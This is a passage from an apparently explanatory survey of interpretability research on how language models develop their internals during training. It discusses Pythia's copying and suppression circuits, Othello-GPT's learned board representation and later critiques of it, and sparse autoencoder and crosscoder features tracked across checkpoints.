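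Some other tasks show a related pattern. For sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", disrupting the activations at "23" improved performance at step 1,000 and reduced it at the end of training in all three main Pythia models. Only two of the three performed below chance at step 1,000, so information can go from harmful to helpful even in a model that was not performing below chance. Subject-verb agreement showed no such reversal, since disrupting a distracting noun between the subject and the verb helped slightly throughout training.

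Dahiya and Blondin limit their full account, in which copying develops before suppression, to Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B, and don't claim that the other models use the same mechanism. The official Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly when each part develops. They trained their own 160M model with checkpoints every 50 steps, and it followed the same general sequence. But its copying heads had a smaller effect and stood out less clearly from matched sets of other heads.

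These experiments contradict nothing that Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 about the finished model, and the correction by Zhang and colleagues matters more for explaining that model's answers. The checkpoints show that copying was already pushing the Pythia models towards the repeated name before the main suppressing head worked at all. The circuit in these models therefore did not begin as a weaker version of itself and gradually improve, although someone who knew only the finished circuit might reasonably assume that it did.

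### Why copying comes first

Dahiya and Blondin suggest two possible reasons why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may be useless until copying has made the repeated name a likely prediction. Or the training data may favour copying, for instance because it helps with far more text than suppression does.

Their experiments with small models trained from scratch give some support to the second idea. In one experiment, the correct answer was the last of three symbols in 90 to 98 per cent of examples. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first and the correct answer was the middle one. All ten runs fell below chance on these rarer examples before learning them. In nine runs, disrupting the repeated symbol improved performance at first and later worsened it, as it did in Pythia.

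In another experiment, the researchers mixed sentences from the naming task into ordinary text. When these made up 5 or 15 per cent of the training sequences, accuracy on new names dipped below 50 per cent and then rose to about 90. At 30 per cent there was no dip, but accuracy on new names reached only 76 per cent. Without these sentences, the model never learned the task.

These altered runs show that the mix of training data can produce or prevent a dip, but not that it explains the order in Pythia. Both explanations could be true. To separate them, one could hold back the copying heads during training, much as Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues fixed parts of the induction circuit, and see when the suppressing head forms. A delay until copying appears would support the first explanation. If the head forms at the usual time, suppression doesn't depend on copying, and the data become the more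 likely explanation.

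## Board-state representations in a model trained on Othello moves

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without ever seeing a board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found that its activations contain the state of every square, and that editing this information changes the moves it predicts. They studied fully trained networks and an untrained one. Later work corrected their description of the representation's form and disputed its significance, again mostly using final weights, so researchers still know little about how the representation develops during training.

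### A model that sees only moves

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. An occupied square stays occupied, but its disc can change colour many times, and a list of moves doesn't include its current colour.

Li and colleagues gave the model one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. The tokens don't show which squares are neighbours. The model had eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on most of a set of about 140,000 games by strong human players. The first copy's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per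 cent for an untrained network.

The researchers removed every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, then trained a model on the rest. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time, which shows that the first copy had not simply memorised games.

### Probes and the untrained network

To look for the board, Li and colleagues trained probes that take the residual stream vector x and classify each square as black, white or empty. They used two kinds:

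- Linear: softmax(Wx), where W is a matrix the probe learns and softmax turns scores into probabilities.
- Nonlinear: softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This is a small neural network in its own right.

A nonlinear probe might work out the board for itself from whatever the activations reveal about past moves. The researchers therefore trained the same probes on a randomly initialised network. Even random weights pass on some information about the input, so the useful comparison is between the untrained and trained networks. These are the lowest error rates across the eight layers:

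| Probe | Untrained | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. One that identified the occupied squares but assigned their colours at random would be wrong about 23.5 per cent of the time. The linear probes did little better than this, so they apparently recovered which squares were occupied but not much about which player held them.

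The nonlinear probe's 1.7 per cent error rate is much more impressive, because an identical probe on a model with random weights got a quarter of the squares wrong. Training must have made the board state much easier to decode. But the baseline doesn't completely rule out that training only arranged the move history in a convenient form and the probe worked out the board from it. The baseline also can't show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

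### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested this by changing the represented state of one square at a time. They repeatedly applied the update

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's loss if the edited board were the correct answer, and α sets the size of the step. This is like a training step, except that the weights stay fixed and the activations change. Later layers can partly restore the original board from activations the edit hasn't touched, so the researchers repeated the procedure at the last token in every layer from the fourth to the eighth.

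If the edited board has N legal moves, the model's top N predictions should be those moves. The researchers counted each illegal move in this list, and each legal move missing from it, as an error. Over 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without editing. In another 1,000 cases, the edit produced a board that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

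The edits are stronger evidence than an accurate probe. They were designed only to change the probe's reading of one square, yet the predicted moves changed as the rules of Othello require. The results on unreachable boards are especially convincing because no list of legal moves leads to those boards, so the predictions couldn't come from memorizing what usually follows a similar list.

### Why the coding of a square matters

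Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this conclusion resulted from labelling occupied squares as black or white. Using the same released weights, they trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Accuracy rose from 75.0 per cent with the old labels to 99.6 per cent with the new ones, at the best layer for each.

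For example, suppose the model stores m = +1 if the disc on F5 belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. It also stores t = +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

| Disc on F5 | Player to move | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 |

A linear probe can read "mine" directly from m, but it cannot read the colour. To do so, it would need numbers a, b and d that make am + bt + d positive in the two black rows and negative in the two white rows. The expressions for the two black rows add up to 2d, and so do those for the two white rows, so d would have to be both positive and negative. A nonlinear probe can read the colour because |m + t| is 2 for black discs and 0 for white ones, and two ReLU units can compute |m + t|.

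The relative coding suits the game because a legal move for either player is to an empty square next to a line of "yours" that ends in "mine". The model can therefore use one set of rules for every turn.

It also makes editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, without repeated gradient steps. Flipping a disc this way gave 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the earlier method's 0.12. Erasing a disc gave 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method. Such precise control over the model's moves suggests that the model itself uses these directions.

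Their untrained baseline is harder to interpret because it was only 34 to 37 per cent accurate, whereas Li and colleagues' linear probes on random weights were more than 70 per cent accurate. Choosing the most common state of each square at each move would give 61.8 per cent, so a well-trained probe should not do much worse. Probes on the trained network are far more accurate than either baseline, but Li and colleagues' 2022 figures are the safer comparison.

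| Claim | Support left without checkpoints | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model represents the board | All of it: probes on trained and untrained networks | Unused |
| The model uses this representation to predict moves | All of it: edits to the finished model | Unused |
| The representation is linear when squares are "mine" or "yours" | All of it: new probes and edits on the same weights | Unused |
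| Training produced the representation | All of it: the trained network has it and the untrained one doesn't | Unused |

The last claim is about training but needs no checkpoints, because it compares only the start and end of training. Neither paper examined what happened in between. In an appendix, Li and colleagues adapted a style of plot from an earlier study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The original plots showed when in training AlphaZero acquired various chess concepts. Li and colleagues replaced the training axis with probe size.

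### One board or many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account as two steps: the model updates its internal board, then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that this is incomplete. From about mid-game, the model often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the whole board. Editing the internal board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without editing. The model therefore seems to use the board alongside simpler methods that don't need all of it.

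In 2024, other researchers studied how the model computes the board and found evidence that it uses many separate rules. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the model towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". This is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The rule applies only to those squares, not to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The group also found 610 neurons that detected, almost perfectly, arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. They couldn't rule out a more compact algorithm working alongside these rules, but their best guess was that there isn't one.

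A person would work out the board after each move from the board before it. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about one layer per move, up to 60, to do this. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it is not surprising to find a large collection of rules working in parallel instead.

The 2022 result was about what the model represents, not how it computes that representation, so the local rules don't refute it. But they make it seem less likely that the model learned Othello as the compact set of rules a person would write.

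### What counts as a world model

Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes the 2022 paper's standard as a simple, interpretable and controllable mapping from activations to the board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) similarly uses the term for a representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. Othello-GPT meets both standards, whether it computes the board with a single algorithm or many rules.

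In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard. After any sequence of moves, a model must be able to produce exactly the continuations that the true state allows. Predicting legal next moves is a weak test of this. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A model that ignored the board and gave every column equal probability would still predict a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

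Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that use longer continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks that the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks that the model finds continuations allowed after only one of them. A transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan almost always predicted a legal turn, but it did badly on these tests, and the street map implied by its outputs looked little like the real one. Vafa and colleagues report that models of Othello and logic puzzles can also perform well on some tasks while still being far from recovering the true world.

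In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how models learn new tasks. They assigned each state a 0 or a 1 at random, fine-tuned a model on a few examples, and checked its predictions on other inputs. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two move lists that produce the same board, and should often give different answers when the boards differ. The Othello models instead tended to give the same answer for different boards if those boards had the same legal next moves.

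This is evidence about what the model learns in further training, which matters to anyone hoping to reuse it. But a model could represent the whole board and still base its new answers on legal moves if those were easier to learn.

### Replies and replications

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the Manhattan model that had done badly in 2024 and found an accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. When they changed the represented location, the model's next turn changed accordingly.

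The model failed because it sometimes represented the wrong location. It stores more than 4,000 intersections in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. In long routes that remain far from their destination, which are rare in training, the signal for the true location weakens and another intersection's signal can become stronger. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the true location, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691.

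This is good evidence that poor behaviour doesn't prove a poor internal map. It doesn't show that Vafa and colleagues' tests were wrong, since the model did behave incoherently. The evidence also concerns navigation, and Othello models may fail for other reasons.

The original finding has replicated well:

- *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the "mine" and "yours" probe works even on an Othello model with one layer.
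- Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, compared seven kinds of language model, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy using a method that doesn't need labelled boards, which avoids some of the doubts about probes.
- Chawla and colleagues changed the rules of Othello and trained models on two versions at once. Directions found with a probe for one version could edit the board in the other almost as well as that version's own probe.
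- Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models on lists of chess moves and found linear probes that classified squares with 99.6 per cent accuracy. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that in chess, too, linear probes work for "mine" and "yours" but not for white and black.

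These results make it unlikely that the Othello finding depends on one architecture or training run, but other models may not represent their worlds square by square. According to *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), a transformer trained on Sudoku organises its representation around the groups of cells that the rules constrain, rather than around single cells. Probing only for single cells could miss this, much as the 2022 probes missed the distinction between "mine" and "yours".

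### The little that is known about training

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) asked why an Othello model represents squares that do not affect which moves are legal next. Their probes read these squares less accurately than the others, but still better than chance. This agrees with the 2025 finding that Othello models favour the set of legal moves over the full board.

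They divided the training signal for a representation at a given position into three parts:

- Direct: the representation helps to predict the next move.
- Pre-caching: later positions read the representation through attention, so it helps to predict later moves.
- Sharing: the same weights operate at every position, so something they learn at one position also appears at others.

After training a model and fitting the probes, Rofin and colleagues retrained the model from scratch with the same random seed and data order. At each step, they calculated how far each part of the signal moved the representation towards its final form, then added up the results. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for these totals.

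| Part of the signal | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct signal could well be zero for squares that don't affect the next move. The model still learns these squares because the other two parts are positive, and sharing appears to contribute the most. This explains why the model represents the whole board and why it represents some squares better than others.

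The claim that irrelevant squares are harder to read doesn't use checkpoints, but its explanation needs them because it relies on measurements taken throughout training. The researchers summed these measurements, so the totals don't show whether the model learned some squares, or some parts of the computation, before others.

Searches on 6 December 2026 found no study that probes an Othello model's board representation at successive training checkpoints. New work still tends to examine the finished model. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for instance, reads Othello-GPT's residual stream after layer 5 to study how the model detects rule violations.

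The closest evidence comes from Beckmann and colleagues, who trained a smaller Manhattan model for 300,000 steps and examined 12 checkpoints. They measured whether an intersection's representation gave exactly the right set of legal turns and how reliably they could identify the taxi's location.

| Step | Right set of legal turns | Intersections identified at least 50% of the time | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time |
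|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 700 | 38.6% | 20.4% | 3.8% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 43.5% | 8.8% |
| 3,000 | 98.0% | 80.4% | 21.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 71.1% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

The model learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell intersections apart. The gap is smaller with the 50 per cent threshold, but the order is the same up to step 3,000. Early on, the model grouped intersections that allow the same turns, and it mostly kept these groups as it learned to distinguish the intersections within them. Edits to the represented location became reliable last, well after probes could decode it.

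These claims about order require checkpoints, and the checkpoints come from only one run. The comparison with Othello is also inexact, because an intersection always allows the same turns, while the legal moves in Othello change as discs change colour.

Two other studies describe a similar progression from simple constraints to more complete ones, but they examined only the models' outputs. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) found that a chess model first learned to move only its own pieces. This model receives the full position as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct a hidden board. *TACIT* (2026) reports that a model that draws maze solutions first learned about walls and endpoints, then began to produce connected paths around epoch 25. Better drawings are weak evidence of a new internal representation, though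 the paper interprets the change as the appearance of a world model.

Checkpoints could show whether the Othello model learns local rules before it represents the board more fully. If it does, the neurons that recognise legal moves should appear while probes can still read only the squares that matter for the next move, and the other squares should become readable later. If the whole board becomes readable first, the rules for legal moves may depend on that representation. Checkpoints could also show whether the late-game shortcuts develop before or after the model represents the board.

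Such a study would need new probes at every checkpoint, because the directions that encode the board may change during training. Probes fitted only to the final model could miss a board representation that took a different form earlier, just as restricted loss would be misleading for a network that adds numbers by another algorithm. Even a clear order of development wouldn't show whether the finished model relies mainly on local rules or on a unified board.

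## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into thousands or millions of directions, many of which match something recognisable, such as Arabic script or bugs in code. Researchers don't have to choose labels in advance, as they did to find the board in Othello-GPT, and no comparable list of labels exists for a language model. The best-known results, from 2023 and 2024, used only finished models. The most serious doubts about them came from experiments on untrained networks and from fitting sparse autoencoders to the same model twice. Studies that follow features through training checkpoints have so far mostly shown when the features appear.

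### More features than neurons

Single neurons are often poor units for describing a network because many are polysemantic, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) defines as activating in several unrelated contexts. For example, one neuron in the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

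A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but when n is large it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, errors occur when many features are active together, so superposition works best when each feature is rarely active.

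For example, a model with only two numbers in its activations could represent three features by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart:

- Korean text: (1, 0)
- Citations: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Computer code: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each of the two numbers then responds to more than one feature, and neither means anything by itself.

Neurons can respond to several unrelated features even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which so few neurons could be active that superposition was impossible, and single neurons still responded to more than one feature. They explain this with an example of one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and splits its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it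 fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two contexts. This persuaded the researchers to leave the model unchanged and look for features after training.

### From activations to a sparse code

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations through a wide middle layer in which most units are zero for any given input. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record the activation vectors at one place in the model, and train the autoencoder on them. The model's weights stay fixed.

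The encoder computes an activation for each feature, and the decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) d_i

The autoencoder learns the vectors e_i and d_i and the offsets b_i and c. The directions d_i together make up its dictionary. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the activation of each feature, and λ sets its weight. Including the length of d_i prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Many newer autoencoders, known as TopK autoencoders, instead keep only the k most active features for each token.

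Suppose the dictionary contains the three directions above, the encoder uses the same directions, and the offsets are zero. The activation vector (−1, 1.73) then has dot products of −1, 2 and −1 with the three directions. After ReLU, the code is (0, 2, 0), which means the citation feature is active with strength 2. The reconstruction is exact and the penalty is 2λ. Describing the same vector with directions along the two axes would take strengths of 1 and 1.73, for a penalty of 2.73λ, so training favours the dictionary with a citation direction.

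The method is less accurate when features coincide. If Korean text and a citation are both present with strength 2, the vector is (1, 1.73) and the code is (1, 1, 0). The autoencoder identifies the right features, but at half their true strength.

### A one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096.

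One sparse autoencoder feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature and 98 per cent of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

The autoencoder learns only from activations, so a feature's effect on the model's output is independent evidence. Removing the Arabic feature's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Holding features at a high value while the model generated text produced text that matched the features' descriptions.

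The team chose the Arabic feature because it was easy to check. To judge more typical features, one member scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for features, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 for neurons, which meant the scorer couldn't guess what they represented. In a larger test, the language model Claude wrote descriptions of features and neurons and used them to predict which tokens each one makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

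The dictionary leaves out some of what the layer does. Replacing the MLP activations with the dictionary's reconstructions preserved 79 per cent of the loss reduction the layer provides, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5 per cent.

The number of features also depends partly on the dictionary size researchers choose. In the smallest dictionary, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three: one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Larger dictionaries had even more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suspect that small dictionaries summarise groups of closely related features, but also consider that there may be no correct number.

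Two comparisons in the paper use weights other than those of the original model, but neither uses training history. For the first, the researchers repeated the training run with a different random seed and fitted a second dictionary to the new network. The typical feature had a counterpart whose activations correlated with its own at 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. For the second, they shuffled the entries of every trained weight matrix and fitted a dictionary to the result. It contained many features for single tokens, such as "file" or "nature", and others that the researchers couldn't make sense of. The shuffled network belongs with the untrained baselines because the arrangement of its weights is random, even though the individual values came from training.

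### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together these explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the features were "dead", meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

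Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated from 0 to 3 how well passages matched the proposed descriptions of four chosen features. Passages that activated a feature strongly almost always matched its description, and those that activated it weakly matched less well. In a separate comparison of random samples, features were easier to explain than neurons. For 82 per cent of the features tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

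Some features are very general. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another feature responds to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to a spelling mistake in an English sentence.

The researchers tested what these features do by fixing their values while the model ran:

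- With the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.
- With the code-error feature at a high value, the model invented an error message for correct code. With the feature at a strongly negative value, it predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the bug.
- With a feature for addition at five times its maximum, the model was shown a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and answered 3.

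These tests show that the directions affect the output in ways that fit their descriptions. The tests are weaker evidence of how the model normally works, because values this high never occur in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to tell whether their features capture the model's actual computation, and that their set of features is incomplete.

| Claim | Support left without checkpoints | Grade |
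|---|---|---|
| Features are easier to interpret than neurons | All of it: ratings by people and models | Unused |
| Features affect the output as their descriptions suggest | All of it: ablation and steering of finished models | Unused |
| A second training run leads to similar features | All of it: a repeated run | Unused |
| Training creates structure beyond the statistics of single tokens | All of it: a comparison with shuffled weights | Unused |

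### Plausible features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-weight comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted autoencoders to each trained model, to the same model at step 0, and to copies whose random weights matched the trained weights in average size and spread. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features, then used the descriptions to judge which tokens had activated them.

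The trained and random networks often received similar scores, especially among the larger models. The random networks also scored much higher than a control that gave every appearance of a token a new random vector, which scored close to chance. This helps explain the result, because each token in an ordinary random network still has its own fixed vector, and the random layers preserve enough of it for an autoencoder to pick out individual words. A description such as "responds to the word *file*" is then accurate and scores highly, even though the network has learned nothing.

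However, the features differed in kind. Those in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those in the trained models covered more and more different tokens in later layers, as one would expect of abstract concepts. This fits what Bricken and colleagues saw in their shuffled network, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The result mainly undermines the automated score. The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its new title describes the finding more fairly.

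The problem may be worse for text than for other data. Heap and colleagues point out that in earlier work on chess, autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

A high average interpretability score in the 2023 and 2024 results is therefore poor evidence of learned features. This problem doesn't affect the ablation and steering tests, because a network with random weights makes no sensible predictions for a feature to influence. The correction again required no intermediate checkpoints, because it used the step-0 weights only as an untrained baseline.

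### Two dictionaries for one model

A second doubt is whether a dictionary lists the model's own features or just one of many possible sets. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

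Two dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42 per cent of them. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, the figure was only 30 per cent. Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the proportion of features unique to one dictionary. Among nine trained on the same layer of Pythia, about 35 per cent of an average dictionary's features appeared in no other. Many of these had clear meanings, so they weren't simply noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in another dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

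These figures may not carry over to the earlier papers. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, as in 2023 and 2024, agreed more than TopK dictionaries. But larger dictionaries agreed less, and those for Claude 3 Sonnet were 8 to 256 times the size of the one for Llama. Longer training increased agreement, although *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

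The correlation of 0.72 in Bricken and colleagues' second-seed comparison is good evidence that many features recur. But because the comparison changed the model and the autoencoder together and allowed several features to have the same counterpart, it can't separate the model's contribution to the remaining difference from the autoencoder's.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. This has little effect on claims about individual features. If removing a direction makes the model worse at Arabic, that remains true whether or not another dictionary contains the same direction. Claims about a whole dictionary are less reliable, because a feature missing from one dictionary, such as a feature for deception, might appear in another.

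### Why features are hard to follow

A dictionary fitted to the finished Pythia model contains a direction for plural subjects, but it may not show when the model learned to recognise them, because the model may have used a different direction earlier. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that such changes are typical. In Pythia 160M, most features had nearly perpendicular directions before and after about step 1,000, and they continued to rotate slowly until the end of training. The final dictionary should therefore work less well the earlier the checkpoint, and be almost useless before step 1,000.

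When each checkpoint gets a new dictionary, features have no fixed identity across checkpoints, whereas neuron 213 is the same unit throughout a run, although its function may change. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that matching features between separate dictionaries is prone to error, because even two dictionaries for the same checkpoint differ. A feature might seem to vanish only because the second autoencoder divided the activations into features differently. SAE-Track is meant to limit this problem by starting each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one.

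Crosscoders avoid the matching step by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. If x_c is the activation vector at checkpoint c for a given token, a crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

The code f is the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix E_c and decoder matrix D_c. Feature 500 is therefore the same feature throughout, while its direction can change. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and the penalties for all the checkpoints:

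Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖D_c,i‖

The vector D_c,i gives the direction of feature i at checkpoint c, and its length is the decoder norm. If the feature plays no part in a checkpoint's activations, any length above zero makes the reconstruction worse and adds to the penalty, so training pushes the norm towards zero. The norm therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present. If a feature has an activation of 2 and decoder norms of 0, 0.5 and 1 at three successive checkpoints, it contributes vectors of length 0, 1 and 2. To compare two checkpoints, researchers divide the later norm by the sum of both. For the last two checkpoints in this example, the result is 1/1.5, or 0.67. A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both, and a value near 1 means it is almost absent from the earlier one.

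The crosscoder calculates f from all the checkpoints together, so a feature can be active on a token because of what the finished model represents there. A high norm at an early checkpoint therefore shows that the early activations vary with the feature, but not that the early model had the same concept. Ge and colleagues used linear probes to check that norms are a reasonable guide to a feature's strength. A crosscoder keeps the same feature numbering across checkpoints, but a different crosscoder might find different features.

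### When features form in Pythia

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, including all 20 from before step 10,000. They used one middle layer from each model, with dictionaries of up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger.

Most features developed in one of two ways. Some were present in the random starting weights, dropped and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at different times after that. Once formed, most of these later features lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

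The first group probably consists of the kind of features that Heap and colleagues found in untrained networks. These features fade and others replace them, which supports the view that a finished model's features come mostly from training. This is the clearest case of checkpoints strengthening a claim about finished models, although the untrained baselines had already supported it.

More complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak. In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

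This order makes sense, since an induction head depends on a previous-token head. But the induction features are dated surprisingly late. Xu found working induction heads in Pythia 1B after about 6 billion tokens, or roughly step 3,000. The models differ in size, and Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out induction features in a single layer, so their crosscoder might have missed earlier ones elsewhere. A feature can also keep growing long after the heads that produce it begin to work. A feature's date may therefore differ from that of the circuit behind it.

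The researchers also used gradients to estimate how much each feature helped the 160M model choose the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk" and where they end. Three of these later features were each the most important at different times. In ablation tests, removing a few tens of features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few tens recovered it. This turnover in the most important feature resembles the turnover among attention heads in the induction and name-choosing circuits.

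### Which features matter at which stage

A feature may be present at a checkpoint without affecting the task being studied. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore measured each feature's effect on subject-verb agreement. They estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature were set to zero, then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total across all the checkpoints compared.

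They studied Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B. For each model, they picked four checkpoints around sharp changes in accuracy or activations, and trained crosscoders with dictionaries of 16,384 features on two or three checkpoints at a time. In Pythia, accuracy on grammatical tests rose from about 50 per cent at 128 million tokens to over 90 per cent at 4 billion (about step 2,000). This agrees with the turning point Ge and colleagues found.

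These are some of the Pythia features, with the share of each one's effect that falls at each checkpoint:

| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
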